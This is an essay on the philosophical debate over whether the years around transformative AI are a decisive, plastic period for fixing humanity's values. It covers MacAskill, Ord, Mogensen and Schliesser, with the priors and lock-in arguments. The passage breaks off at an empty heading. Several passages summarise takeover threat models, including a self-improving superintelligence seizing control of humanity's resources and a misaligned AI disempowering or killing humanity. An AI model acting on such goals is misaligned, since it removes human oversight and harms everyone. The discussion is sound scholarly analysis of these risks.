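# Is the Transition to Transformative AI an Unusually Plastic Period for Shaping Values?

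## Where the question comes from

Some philosophers and AI researchers think the years around the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence will be an unusually good time to shape the values that guide humanity from then on. They expect those values, and the institutions and AI systems that embody them, to be easy to change for a while and then hard to change, perhaps for as long as civilisation lasts. If they are right, a modest effort in those years would achieve more than a far larger one a century earlier or later. Other philosophers doubt this. They argue that very few of the periods in which a person might live can be decisive, and that people who come later will know more and may have at least as good a chance to influence those values.

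### Why timing matters to a longtermist

The dispute began among longtermists, who think that how good our actions are depends mainly on their effects on the very long-run future. Their argument starts from how many people could live in that future. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill calculated that even if only a billion people lived in each remaining century, ten thousand trillion people would still be to come. Settling other star systems would make that number many times larger. Anyone who values a life in the distant future as much as a life today, and who thinks humanity has a fair chance of lasting that long, will conclude that nearly all the value at stake lies in the future.

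If the aim is to do good over billions of years, waiting two centuries loses only a tiny fraction of the total, and money can grow in the meantime. In the published version of his essay, *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2022), MacAskill calculates that a fund earning a real return of 5% a year would be 17,000 times as large after 200 years. If the return beats economic growth by one percentage point, the fund's share of the world economy rises sevenfold over the same period. Longtermists therefore have a standing reason to invest, which means growing resources for later use. MacAskill also counts recruiting more impartial altruists as investment. Direct spending, which means using resources for an effect now, makes sense only if present opportunities are so much better than later ones that the bigger fund can't make up the difference.

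However, this calculation only works if the heirs can still change something when they spend the money. If the course of the future has been set by then, a fortune 17,000 times larger will achieve very little, and it would have been better to act earlier. This is why people are interested in ranking periods of history by how much good a person can do in them.

Longtermism alone does not settle that ranking. MacAskill was a longtermist when he concluded in the chapter that the present is probably not the most influential time.

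### Parfit's hinge

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from Derek Parfit, an Oxford moral philosopher who made versions of the claim over three decades. MacAskill collects the passages. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that the next few centuries will be the most important in human history. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history", because the world had never changed so fast and people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. He thought that if people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" and could go on to spread through the galaxy.

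He went further in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union. He said it now seems fairly likely that there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, this may be the most critical part of the history of the universe, because only humans could start a galaxy-wide civilisation that lasts for billions of years, and they could also prevent it.

Parfit gave little argument for such a large claim. MacAskill notes that in print, Parfit only asserted it while discussing other things. His one argument, given in the talk, was that a very large asteroid could end human history but people who had settled other planets would survive it, so the period before they spread out is the dangerous one. But MacAskill puts the annual risk of such a collision at about one in a hundred million, and astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across. Settling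 space would also not help much against the danger that worries most people in this field, a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). MacAskill thinks it would be only a little harder for such an AI to kill everyone in two planetary systems than in one.

Parfit also spoke of centuries. Much of the later debate concerns the bolder "hinge" claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. MacAskill chose this version for a practical reason, which is that someone deciding today has the same reason to save whether the best time to act is one century away or ten. A claim about the arrival of AI differs from both because it ties influence to an event and leaves the date open. If powerful AI came only in 2100, the years around it could still be the most plastic in history, but most of the people now deciding how to spend their money would not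 live to see them.

### Two views that would make it true

MacAskill knows of two worldviews that might motivate the hinge claim. He calls one the Time of Perils view, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. In 1994 Sagan imagined that on many planets life might appear, then intelligence, then technology powerful enough to destroy the creatures that made it. Some civilisations would limit what anyone may do with that technology and survive, while others would perish. On this view, humanity entered the dangerous period with nuclear weapons, and synthetic biology will soon add pathogens that could kill the entire world population. Within a few centuries, people will either have become wise enough to manage their technology or have spread to so many places that no single disaster could kill them all.

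The philosopher Toby Ord develops the view at length in *The Precipice* (2020). According to MacAskill, Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six, which includes extinction and any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

High risk alone does not make the present decisive. If the risk will be even higher in some later century, that century matters more. If it stays high for ever, humanity will almost certainly die out before long, and there is no vast future to protect. People must also be able to reduce the risk, because otherwise they have no leverage.

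On the Value Lock-In view, people will soon invent a technology that lets the agents alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. The view's best-known proponents, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, think this technology is AI that surpasses human intelligence. In MacAskill's retelling, someone builds an AI that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes it better at producing the next, and within perhaps days or weeks it is more intelligent than the rest of humanity combined. It can then do what it likes with the human species and every resource it can reach, so its own goals determine how those resources are used, unless its makers managed to control it, in which case human preferences do. MacAskill wrote in 2020 that, on this view, almost everything of importance for the fate of the universe happens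 within a few decades or a century, essentially now, which he called "an astonishing claim to make".

The view does not depend on a single runaway machine. By 2025 MacAskill himself was arguing, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), that institutions which AI systems enforce could preserve a set of values just as well. (Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies how to navigate the transition to advanced AI.)

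Value Lock-In is the view that matters for a question about shaping values, because it concerns which values will shape the long future, while Time of Perils is mainly about whether there will be one. Evidence that this century is dangerous doesn't show that values are unusually easy to change. Someone could think it quite possible that an engineered plague kills everyone this century and still believe that moral and political values are as hard to change now as they ever were.

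In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which is still malleable but may at some point cool and set, or shatter first. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical review of the book on Crooked Timber, identifies three contentious claims behind this comparison: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from early plasticity to later rigidity. Each claim could be false independently of the others. For example, society might be changing greatly without anyone being able to direct the change, or it might be easy to direct now and just as easy in a thousand years.

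AI takeover blurs the line between the two views. Almost two-thirds of Ord's one in six, or roughly one chance in ten, comes from misaligned superintelligence, whose goals conflict with what people want. This looks like a peril of the ordinary kind. But MacAskill argues in his 2025 essay that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. To call that outcome bad for the long run, one has to judge that the AI civilisation would be worse than the human one, because there would be a civilisation either way. So the largest single item in Ord's total is to a good extent about whose values last.

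### Transformative AI and the transition

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. Its staff found that most people who heard the definition imagined much too small a change, and they blamed talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something far milder. To show the intended scale, they charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any caused by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

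The transition means the years in which people develop transformative AI and it takes effect, whenever those years fall. It has no clear start or end. Open Philanthropy says in a footnote that by 1810 the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed, although most of it still lay ahead. The unclear boundaries matter because, if AI follows the same pattern, people might lose the chance to alter the outcome while daily life still looks much as it did before.

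Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set the bar at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. AGI is defined by what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. Most people in this debate expect AGI to bring about transformative AI, but either could arrive without the other. AI that automated scientific research and little else might transform the world without being general, and regulators and slow-moving institutions might delay a general system's effects for years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can stand in for human researchers to drive a century of technological progress in under ten years, with hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession.

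Progress towards such systems has been quick. In May 2026, Jack Clark listed some of the milestones in *Import AI 458*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research: AI passed the bar exam in March 2023, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold a year later, and co-authored new mathematical proofs in 2025. Models have kept improving in the half-year since.

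### Who holds what

MacAskill is the central figure, and he has taken both sides. In 2022 he thought the claim that we live at the hinge of history was "quite unlikely to be true" and concluded that impartial altruists should generally invest. By 2025 he had really changed his view on AI timelines, as he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and he now expects about a third of the variance in the future's value to disappear this century.

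Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had reached the hinge claim earlier, by thinking about AI. On his blog Cold Takes, in *The "most important century" blog post series* (2021), he argued that this could be the most important century ever for humanity because advanced AI may speed up science. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post in that series, he estimated a more than 10% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He also gave at least even odds that, if it does arrive, humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events.

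Two critics challenged MacAskill's scepticism without relying on AI forecasts. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) that neither of MacAskill's two arguments against the hinge claim is convincing, and that MacAskill changed the subject, since Parfit meant a time when survival itself is in doubt. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to MacAskill in 2020. He doubted that the most important decade had already begun, but thought the idea that this is the decisive century was plausible enough to justify working directly on its problems.

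Ord's position is harder to classify. The EA Forum's entry *Hinge of history* lists him, with Parfit and Karnofsky, among those who explicitly endorse the idea that we live at the hinge. But in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he said that self-improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps speeding up in a runaway process. His case for the hinge doesn't depend on such an explosion, since it began with nuclear weapons.

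## What makes a period plastic, pivotal or influential

People who call a period the hinge of history may mean that values are easy to change then, that changes made then will last, that events in those years greatly affect the future, or that someone alive then can do an unusual amount of good. A period can have any one of these properties without the others, and MacAskill and his critics disagree partly because they have different ones in mind.

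### Four properties that come apart

Plasticity is how easily people can change values, and the institutions and AI systems that carry them, at a given time. Persistence is how long a change lasts. In sixteenth-century England the official religion was easy to change, at least for a monarch, and for a while no change lasted. Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. MacAskill mentions the two queens in his Forethought essay to show how often rulers try to eliminate rival beliefs, but they also show that plasticity matters little without persistence. Almost none of Mary's changes lasted, while Elizabeth's church still exists, so persistence depends on the particular change and on later events as well as on the period.

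A time is pivotal if the course of the future depends on what happens then, whether or not anyone alive knows this or can affect it. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could shape the entire future of the human race but does not know it and has no way of finding out. He calls such a time pivotal but not influential. At some pivotal times, no one has any opportunity to shape the future. If a large asteroid had narrowly missed the Earth in 1600, that year would have been pivotal, but no one could have changed the asteroid's path.

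MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good a person can do by directly spending a unit of resources then, with each possible result weighted by its probability. The measure covers good of every kind, so a time can be influential even when values are very hard to change, for example if there is a cheap way to prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone.

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) relates these properties by splitting the value that an event adds to the world into three factors. Suppose that, given the event, a feature of the world such as a good law lasts for time T and contributes total value V. Let ΔT and ΔV be the differences the event makes to T and V. Significance is ΔV/ΔT, the added value per unit of extra time. Persistence is T. Contingency is ΔT/T, the share of the feature's duration that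 depends on the event. The product of the three is ΔV.

In the paper's example, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. An event causes it to exist in all four periods instead of only periods 2 and 3. Persistence is then 4, contingency is a half because two of the four periods depend on the event, and significance is 4.5, the average of the 1 and the 8 that the event adds. The product is 9, which equals the total value of the two extra periods.

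None of the three factors is plasticity. The same report comes closest to it when it breaks down the value of doing more work on a problem:

dEV/dW = dEV/dX × dX/dW

Here EV is the expected value of the world, W is the work people do and X is their progress on the problem. If the problem is to improve a society's values, dX/dW is a fair proxy for plasticity, since it measures how much progress a little more work produces. Persistence and contingency affect dEV/dX, the value of that progress. The product of the two is close to what MacAskill means by influentialness. A period scores almost nothing if change is easy but fleeting, or if change would last forever but nobody can bring it about. The formula also assumes that whoever does the work knows which direction counts as progress, which the hunter-gatherer doesn't.

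### What MacAskill's definition includes

MacAskill adapted his measure from the economist Philip Trammell's model of when philanthropists should spend their money. In the basic version, the expected good they do at a given time depends on how much they spend, how quickly extra spending becomes less useful, and a scale factor for how good the opportunities are then. MacAskill calls this scale factor influentialness because he worried that Trammell's term, "hingeyness", sounded too unserious.

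The measure concerns what people could do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have discouraged him from entering politics, but chose not to. That person counts as highly influential despite having changed nothing. The example depends on the foreknowledge. An acquaintance of the young Hitler who had the same chance but didn't know its importance would be in the same position as the hunter-gatherer.

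Influence therefore depends on knowledge. People may lack influence because they have no unusually good opportunities or because they don't understand the ones they have. So MacAskill can say that future people could be more influential than we are even if their opportunities are worse, because their scientific and moral knowledge may be much better.

The probabilities in the calculation are our own, which is confusing when future people will know things we don't. MacAskill handles this with the standard method for valuing information. Suppose you have a 60% chance of using some resources well, which would be worth 1 unit, and otherwise achieve nothing. If a future person has an 80% chance, it is worth losing up to 0.2 units of value to pass the resources on. He treats changing opportunities the same way. Suppose your best option is worth 1 unit, and you think a future person is equally likely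 to have an option worth 2 or one worth 0.5. Passing the resources on is then worth 1.25 on average, so it is the better choice. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, passing them on is worth 0.65, and it is better to use them yourself now. MacAskill admits that it is somewhat cold-hearted to think of future people as machines for converting resources into good outcomes.

Finally, he counts only direct spending. If he also counted investment, earlier generations would always have an argument for being more influential, because they could let their money grow and give it to whichever later generation had the best opportunities. So he can say that people in 1600 had less influence than people today and still accept that a fortune saved since 1600 could do a great deal of good now.

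MacAskill also thinks that ranking times is too coarse for making decisions. Even if the present were the most influential time in history, a farmer in the rural Central African Republic could not reach the opportunities that make it so. He therefore suggests ranking persons-at-times, which means comparing a particular person in one year with a particular person in another. Such a ranking would help decide who should receive resources as well as when. This matters for AI because a period might offer enormous leverage to a few hundred people at companies and in governments and hardly any to everyone else.

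### Mogensen's objections to the definition

Mogensen thinks MacAskill has not defined influence precisely enough to support his arguments. Mogensen first asks whose beliefs determine the expected value. MacAskill says that Europeans in 1600 had little influence largely because they knew so little, yet he also says that the probabilities in the definition are ours. By our probabilities, some actions available to them might have been enormously valuable. On that definition, their ignorance kept them from knowing how much expected good they could do but did not reduce it.

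Moral error raises a similar problem. MacAskill considers moral progress the most important reason why people today have more influence than people in 1600, who thought slavery natural and just. But false moral beliefs make people less likely to choose the best option without shrinking the range of good they could do. In the case of the bystander in 1910, MacAskill insisted that what people actually choose is irrelevant.

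Mogensen offers a repair, which he credits to an anonymous referee and to Ben Eggleston. We suppose that the person in 1600 sincerely tried to do the most good, work out what they would have chosen given their own factual and moral beliefs, and then use our beliefs to judge how much good that choice would have done. For example, a well-meaning European who believed that witches could summon storms might have paid for witch trials, which we would count as harm. The repair gives MacAskill the results he wants about 1600, and the informed bystander still qualifies as influential. It is slightly awkward because we must also suppose that past people cared specifically about direct spending, but Mogensen doesn't consider that fatal.

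However, the repair makes the ranking depend heavily on the moral views of whoever makes it. Snodin, in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, is sympathetic to the idea that moral views have changed like fashions without progressing, and that more recent societies seem better to us because they think more like us. If so, our descendants may drift away from our values just as we drifted from those of people in 1600. We would then have less reason to trust them with our resources, and by our own standards the present would be more influential than MacAskill supposes.

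Mogensen's deepest objection is that the line between direct spending and investment is hard to draw. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting impartial altruists as investment. But he also says that people in 1600 may have had one high-leverage opportunity, which was to shape the values of their time, for example through religious institutions, and he seems to treat that as direct spending. The two claims are strictly compatible, since someone can persuade people that judicial torture should end without turning them into impartial altruists. Still, it is hard to see why the line should fall there. It is also unclear whether spending money instead of time on recruitment, or making existing altruists more powerful, would count as direct spending or investment.

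Longtermists can't define investment as whatever aims at results in the distant future, though that is the natural definition. Everything they care about would then count as investment, and they would have no choice to make between spending and saving.

This ambiguity is serious for a period in which values are easy to change, because changing values is what the period would be good for. One workable test might be whether the result still depends on later people choosing to act. Writing a protection for minorities into the rules of a lasting institution would then count as direct spending, while teaching students to care about minorities would count as investment. But many projects do some of both, and even a written rule needs people or AI systems to keep enforcing it.

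Mogensen also finds two readings of "more influential". It could mean that direct spending does more good at one time than at another, or that spending has a greater advantage over investing. The two readings can lead to different decisions. Suppose the good one can do by spending has risen for centuries but has always equalled the good one can do by investing. On the first reading, influence has grown steadily, and one might conclude that it is better to wait. But a person choosing between spending and investing has never had a reason to prefer either. MacAskill wants a concept that helps people decide whether to give now or later, so he needs the comparison with investment.

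### The cooling glass

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a pattern he calls "early plasticity, later rigidity", in which a culture is easy to shape at first and harder to change later. He thinks ancient China followed this pattern. During the Hundred Schools of Thought, many philosophies competed and the culture could have developed in several different ways. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, ideological change was still possible but much more difficult. He believes the world is now living through a global version of the Hundred Schools.

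MacAskill's modern example is the US Constitution. Its framers wrote it in 116 days, and Americans amended it eleven times in the first six years but only once in the last fifty. In a 2022 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Will MacAskill*), he said that such moments of plasticity come when people form a new institution, and he gave the Christian church as another example. If he is right, a period in which people set up many new institutions and AI systems at once would be unusually plastic.

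The amendment record is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures how often the text changes, and the values that govern a country can change in other ways. The legal scholar David Strauss, whom *Remapping Constitutional Theory* (2024) calls the leading proponent of living constitutionalism, holds that a constitution can adapt to new circumstances without formal amendment. According to *The Philosophy of Amendment*, when Americans rarely amended the federal constitution, they were often amending their state constitutions in a frenzy, so a lack of federal amendments did not mean a lack of pressure for change.

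The federal Constitution also remained open to change after its first six years. The amendment that abolished slavery came in 1865, seventy years after the early amendments, and it took a civil war. The need for a war partly supports MacAskill's claim, which is that later change is harder, not impossible.

The Constitution is also an unusual case. *Projecting the Past Into the Future of Constitutionalism* points out that it is the world's oldest written constitution and one of the hardest to amend, so anyone who draws a general law of history from it is generalising from an institution that survived and stayed hard to change. That difficulty was partly a design choice. Harvard Gazette's *Constitution was made to be amended. So what’s stopping us?* (2026) emphasises that the framers meant later generations to amend it, but also quotes the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, who thought its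 whole purpose was to stop a future society from doing whatever it wants. The example shows that people who write an institution's founding rules can make some changes easy for themselves and hard for everyone afterwards, but not that a society's values become harder to change as it ages.

### Schliesser's criticism

The political philosopher Eric Schliesser, who reviewed the book for Crooked Timber, complains that MacAskill never offers a measure of social plasticity or thorough evidence that society is plastic now. He adds that MacAskill sometimes suggests the opposite, as when he writes of "homogeneity" and a "single global culture".

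The complaint about the missing metric is sound. A real measure would have to compare the effort needed to achieve similar changes in values at different times, and neither the Chinese example nor the count of amendments does this. The point about homogeneity is less damaging, because diversity is different from plasticity. A society of many rival sects could be very rigid if nobody left the sect they grew up in, and a uniform society could change quickly if everyone followed the same few sources of opinion. MacAskill told Patel that the world is unusually unified, in that anyone can communicate with anyone instantly, and that it still contains a great diversity of moral views. Both can be true, but they don't show that people change their views more easily than they used to.

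Schliesser also objects that MacAskill treats technology as determining whether values become fixed, and neglects institutions. The age of the Hundred Schools coincided with the Warring States period, and Schliesser suspects that ideas flourished then because no empire could suppress them. Writing, which MacAskill credits with giving ideas influence for thousands of years, also multiplied the ideas in circulation. Schliesser's objection is a good correction to the image of cooling glass, which makes the hardening of values sound like a natural process. Whether AI locks in values would depend on who controls it and under what rules. MacAskill moved partway towards this view in his Forethought essay, which discusses AI-enforced institutions and concentrated power.

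Some of the review's other objections apply mainly to the book. Schliesser says the case for value lock-in assumes something close to world peace, because a paper MacAskill cites describes a scenario in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up one lasting institution. But such an agreement is only one route to lock-in, and MacAskill has since described others, such as the dominance of a single country. Schliesser also faults him for predicting stagnation from economic models of growth. The economist Chad Jones, whose work MacAskill uses, said his results were not a forecast and listed AI among the things that could prove the model wrong. That exception is the relevant case for transformative AI, and MacAskill's later argument instead involves very rapid progress that would end when there was little left to discover.

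Schliesser also objects on moral grounds. He notes that, by MacAskill's own account, most historical examples of long-lasting lock-in came from conquest, which makes locking in values a project for "team evil". This is unfair as a description of MacAskill's aims. Joshua Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, reads him as advising people to leave possibilities open for later generations. In a later post, *On What We Owe The Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) grants that MacAskill wants to preserve a plurality of values, but denies that this amounts to accepting deep moral pluralism.

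Keeping values open to change may itself require power, however. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in later. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that a central authority strong enough to limit competition between values could itself lock them in, and he thinks MacAskill overlooks this danger. The danger affects what people should do in a plastic period more than whether there will be one.

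### The argument in four premises

Those who expect AI to open a window for shaping values usually present the case as a single picture. It is easier to test as separate premises. The following version is a reconstruction, which draws on MacAskill's definitions and on the objections to them:

1. During the transition to transformative AI, people can change values, and the institutions and AI systems that carry them, more easily than at other times.
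2. What people settle during the transition then lasts for a very long time.
3. People who act during the transition can tell which changes are improvements.
4. A unit of effort does more good during the transition than it would if people saved it for later actors.

If all four are true, the transition is an unusually good time to spend resources on shaping values, at least for people in a position to do so.

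The conditions that let one group easily change a society's values will also let the next group change them back, as Elizabeth did, unless change becomes harder in between. The argument for lasting influence therefore depends on plasticity falling after the transition, as well as being high during it.

A plastic period also has to last long enough for people to use it. MacAskill told Patel that promoting better values takes a long time to have an effect, and that anyone who expects "the end of history" within ten years should not try to do it broadly. He added that moral change can now happen much faster than in past centuries, as with the gay rights movement. He also said that if effective altruism, the movement he helped to found, were growing by something like 30% a year, compounding would spread it in much less than centuries. At that rate, a movement becomes about fourteen times as large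 in a decade, but a small movement would still be small compared with the world. A short plastic period would favour people who can change an institution or an AI system directly over those who hope to persuade the public.

Someone could accept that values will be easy to change during the transition and hard to change afterwards, yet doubt that anyone will know which changes to make. If nobody does, the transition would be pivotal but not influential, and people living through it would resemble the hunter-gatherer. They might even do harm, because an error would last as long as an improvement. MacAskill's definition allows for an intermediate case, in which people have some idea of what is better but later people would have a much clearer one. It could then be best to use resources to keep later people free to choose, if the transition would otherwise take that freedom away.

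The comparison with later actors is a separate premise because the other three don't guarantee it. Even a period of great leverage is a poor time to spend resources if we can reliably pass them on to a better one. But if values have become fixed by then, later people may know far more and be able to do far less. Mogensen's point about investment applies here, so advocates of acting during the transition have to show that spending resources then is better than saving them, not just better than spending them in 1600.

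All four premises concern the transition to transformative AI, whenever it happens. The claim that the transition has already begun is separate and needs different evidence, about how soon AI will transform the world. Someone could expect transformative AI within five years and still think that values will be as hard to change then as they have always been. MacAskill wrote that on the Time of Perils and Value Lock-In views "we live at, or are approaching, the hinge of history", which leaves open whether the decisive period has begun.

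MacAskill notes that times before a lock-in event could still be very influential if people then could shape the values of those alive when it happens. A campaign today to change how future AI developers think about minorities might therefore have great leverage even if the transition is decades away. Whether that would make the present influential in his sense depends on whether the campaign counts as direct spending or investment, and his definition is unclear on this. Either way, a donor can ask whether the campaign would do more good than investing the same money and spending it decades later.

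## How improbable it is to live at the decisive time

MacAskill's main argument against the hinge claim is that, before we look at any evidence, we should consider it extremely unlikely that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. If this starting probability, or prior, is low enough, ordinary arguments about AI can't make the claim likely, so his critics have mostly attacked the way he calculates it. Proposed priors range from one in a million trillion to about 30%, partly because they are priors for different claims.

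### A random pick from everyone who will ever live

MacAskill relies on what Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption, which has you reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who ever live. If m people out of n have some property, your prior probability of having it is m/n. In one of MacAskill's examples, before you know anything about how funny you are, your chance of being one of the hundred funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million.

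The same rule gives a very small number when the population includes everyone to come. MacAskill's figure for Earth alone was 10,000 trillion. If people also settled 0.1% of the hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each, the total would be a hundred million times larger, or a trillion trillion. The prior probability of being among the million most influential is then

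10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸

or one in a million trillion. MacAskill compares this to dealing a royal flush from a well-shuffled pack three times in a row. The argument doesn't depend on settling the galaxy, either. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the prior is one in a hundred million, which is about the chance of winning a lottery.

MacAskill applies m/n separately to each possible population and concludes that a person is very unlikely to be both in a vast civilisation and among the most influential people in it. He doesn't claim that a vast future is likely. He chose the property of being among the million most influential people because its frequency is known, since exactly a million people have it however many people there turn out to be.

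MacAskill also considers a weaker claim. Donors may be unable to pass money on for more than about a thousand years, so perhaps they should compare themselves only with people who live in that period. If there are a hundred billion such people, the prior of being among the million most influential rises to one in 100,000. He thinks a similar argument still applies, though he accepts that this claim is much more plausible from the start.

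### Events that can happen only once

Ord thinks a uniform prior, which treats every time or person alike, is the wrong choice. The events that would make a century decisive, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values, can happen only once, so an early one rules out a later one. Early centuries should therefore get more weight, even if no century is riskier than any other.

For example, suppose there is a 1% chance of such an event in each century if none has happened before. The chance that it first happens in the first century is 1%, but this falls to about 0.37% for the 101st century, because the event has probably happened already by then. For the 1,001st century, the chance is below one in a million.

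Nobody knows the true rate, so Ord averages over the possibilities. If every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of the event in the next period as 1/(n+2), after n periods without it. Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 and leads to 1/(2n+2). Under either rule, each period without the event is evidence that the rate is low, so the chance per period keeps falling but never reaches zero.

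*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If none of them contained a decisive event, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 2,002 chance that this century will contain one, and the Jeffreys version gives 1 in 4,002. Ord rounds these to 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000 because the small constants only reflect how one divides up time.

Ord then argues for counting lives instead of years. Roughly a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century is more like a twentieth of human history than a two-thousandth. Counting this way, the chance of a decisive event in the coming century is about 5% by Laplace's rule and 2.5% on the Jeffreys prior. He thought the evidence could easily raise these figures above 10%.

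He didn't insist on the exact formula. His main point was that a reasonable prior declines over time, and that MacAskill's argument works only for someone firmly committed to a prior that doesn't.

### Where Laplace's rule goes wrong

MacAskill replied that he and Ord were discussing different claims. Ord had given a prior for lock-in or extinction this century, while MacAskill wanted a prior for being among the most influential people ever. A lock-in could make this century pivotal without making anyone alive now influential.

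He also argued that Laplace's rule gives absurd answers for similar claims. For example, with n = 0, the first human would have to give a probability of 1/2 to the claim "I am the strongest person ever", even if she knew that billions of people would come after her.

The probabilities also fail to add up. Suppose there will be exactly three people. The first has a 1/2 chance of being the most influential. If she isn't, the second has a 1/3 chance, and if neither is, the third has a 1/4 chance. The total is

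1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 = 3/4

But one of the three has to be the most influential, so the total should be 1.

Another problem is that the answer depends on when we start counting. If we start at the industrial revolution, about two and a half centuries ago, Laplace's rule gives a 22% chance of a decisive event this century. If we start with the first mammals, about two million centuries ago, it gives one in two million. MacAskill admits that m/n also depends on the group we choose, but he thinks this dependence is sensible, since a person is less likely to be the funniest in the world than the funniest in Scotland.

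Finally, he worried about counting the same event many times. Lock-ins of utilitarian, Kantian and fascist values are three different events, none of which has happened. Giving each of twenty such possibilities a 5% chance would make some lock-in this century certain.

Ord answered that he would not use the rule for every superlative, only where one occurrence rules out later ones or where nobody has any idea how many people there will be. This deals with the example of the strongest person, and it also explains why the probabilities in the three-person case sum to only 3/4. One of the three people must be the most influential, so the probabilities for MacAskill's claim should sum to 1. But a lock-in might never happen to any of them, so 3/4 is the right sum for Ord's claim, and the remaining 1/4 is the probability that no lock-in happens.

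Counting lives also makes the choice of start date matter less, because so few people lived in the distant past. This did not fully satisfy MacAskill, who would rather count all conscious beings, and by that measure we are not nearly so early.

To handle the many kinds of lock-in, Ord suggested first estimating, for each kind, the period over which it would have an even chance of happening. Laplace's rule would then be used only to update that estimate as centuries pass without the event. This is a sensible repair, but it means the 5% no longer follows from the rule and a count of past lives alone. It also depends on an initial judgement about how likely lock-in was, which is much of what people disagree about.

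Laplace's rule also fits the past poorly, since it gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on) of getting through 2,000 centuries without a decisive event. Ord conceded that this counts against the prior, although he didn't think it quite ruled it out. The Jeffreys version fits better, giving a chance of about 1 in 80.

This weakens another of Ord's arguments, that anyone who is unsure which prior to use but gives his some real weight would end up with a substantial probability of living at the hinge. Suppose someone initially gives equal weight to Laplace's rule and a fixed risk of one in a million per century. A past without a decisive event is almost certain if the risk is fixed and very unlikely under Laplace's rule. After taking that past into account, they should give Laplace's rule only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right, and the chance of a decisive event this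 century falls to little more than one in a million. Ord accepted that mixing the priors in this way would lessen or even eliminate the effect he had described.

The probability falls less if one counts lives. If history so far consists of twenty blocks, each with as many lives as the coming century, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 21 chance that all twenty would be quiet. The same undecided person would then give the coming century about a 1 in 500 chance of being decisive. That is well below Ord's 5% but far above one in a million trillion.

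In the published chapter, MacAskill discusses the dispute only in a footnote and calls Ord's proposal "a red herring". He agrees that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but he thinks the reasons for this should be treated as evidence, not built into the prior. The simplest reason is that people can affect the future but not the past. He finds that this makes little difference, because the first person who ever lives has only twice as many lives ahead of her as the person in the middle of history.

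That is true of the number of later lives, but it doesn't refute Ord's argument about events that block later events. After a complete lock-in, a person may have trillions of successors but no way to change those successors' values.

### What the tiny prior implies about extinction and lock-in

Ord also objected that MacAskill's method proves too much. If humanity died out this century, it would hardly be surprising that this century was the most influential. So if we can be almost certain that this isn't the most influential century, it seems we can be almost certain that humanity will survive it, without considering any evidence about nuclear weapons or disease.

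Shlegeris put numbers on this, using an early version of MacAskill's argument in which civilisation had a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years. If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, even that chance requires a risk of about one in a billion per century. Shlegeris would instead start from present risks, because we know more about them than about the length of the future. Nuclear war alone might carry a 0.1% risk of extinction per century, and if that is typical, humanity is unlikely to last much more than a thousand centuries.

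MacAskill's later wording avoids this problem. His claim is now about being influential within a vast future, so it implies nothing about how likely that future is or how high today's extinction risk is. Shlegeris agreed that this answered his objection.

However, Ord's complaint remains strong under the new wording for lock-in, the case that matters most for shaping values. If people fix humanity's values this century and a vast civilisation then lives by them, those people are among the most influential ever, provided they understood what they were doing and had a real choice. MacAskill's prior therefore still implies, before any study of AI, that a lock-in people can steer almost certainly won't happen this century.

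### Mogensen's correction

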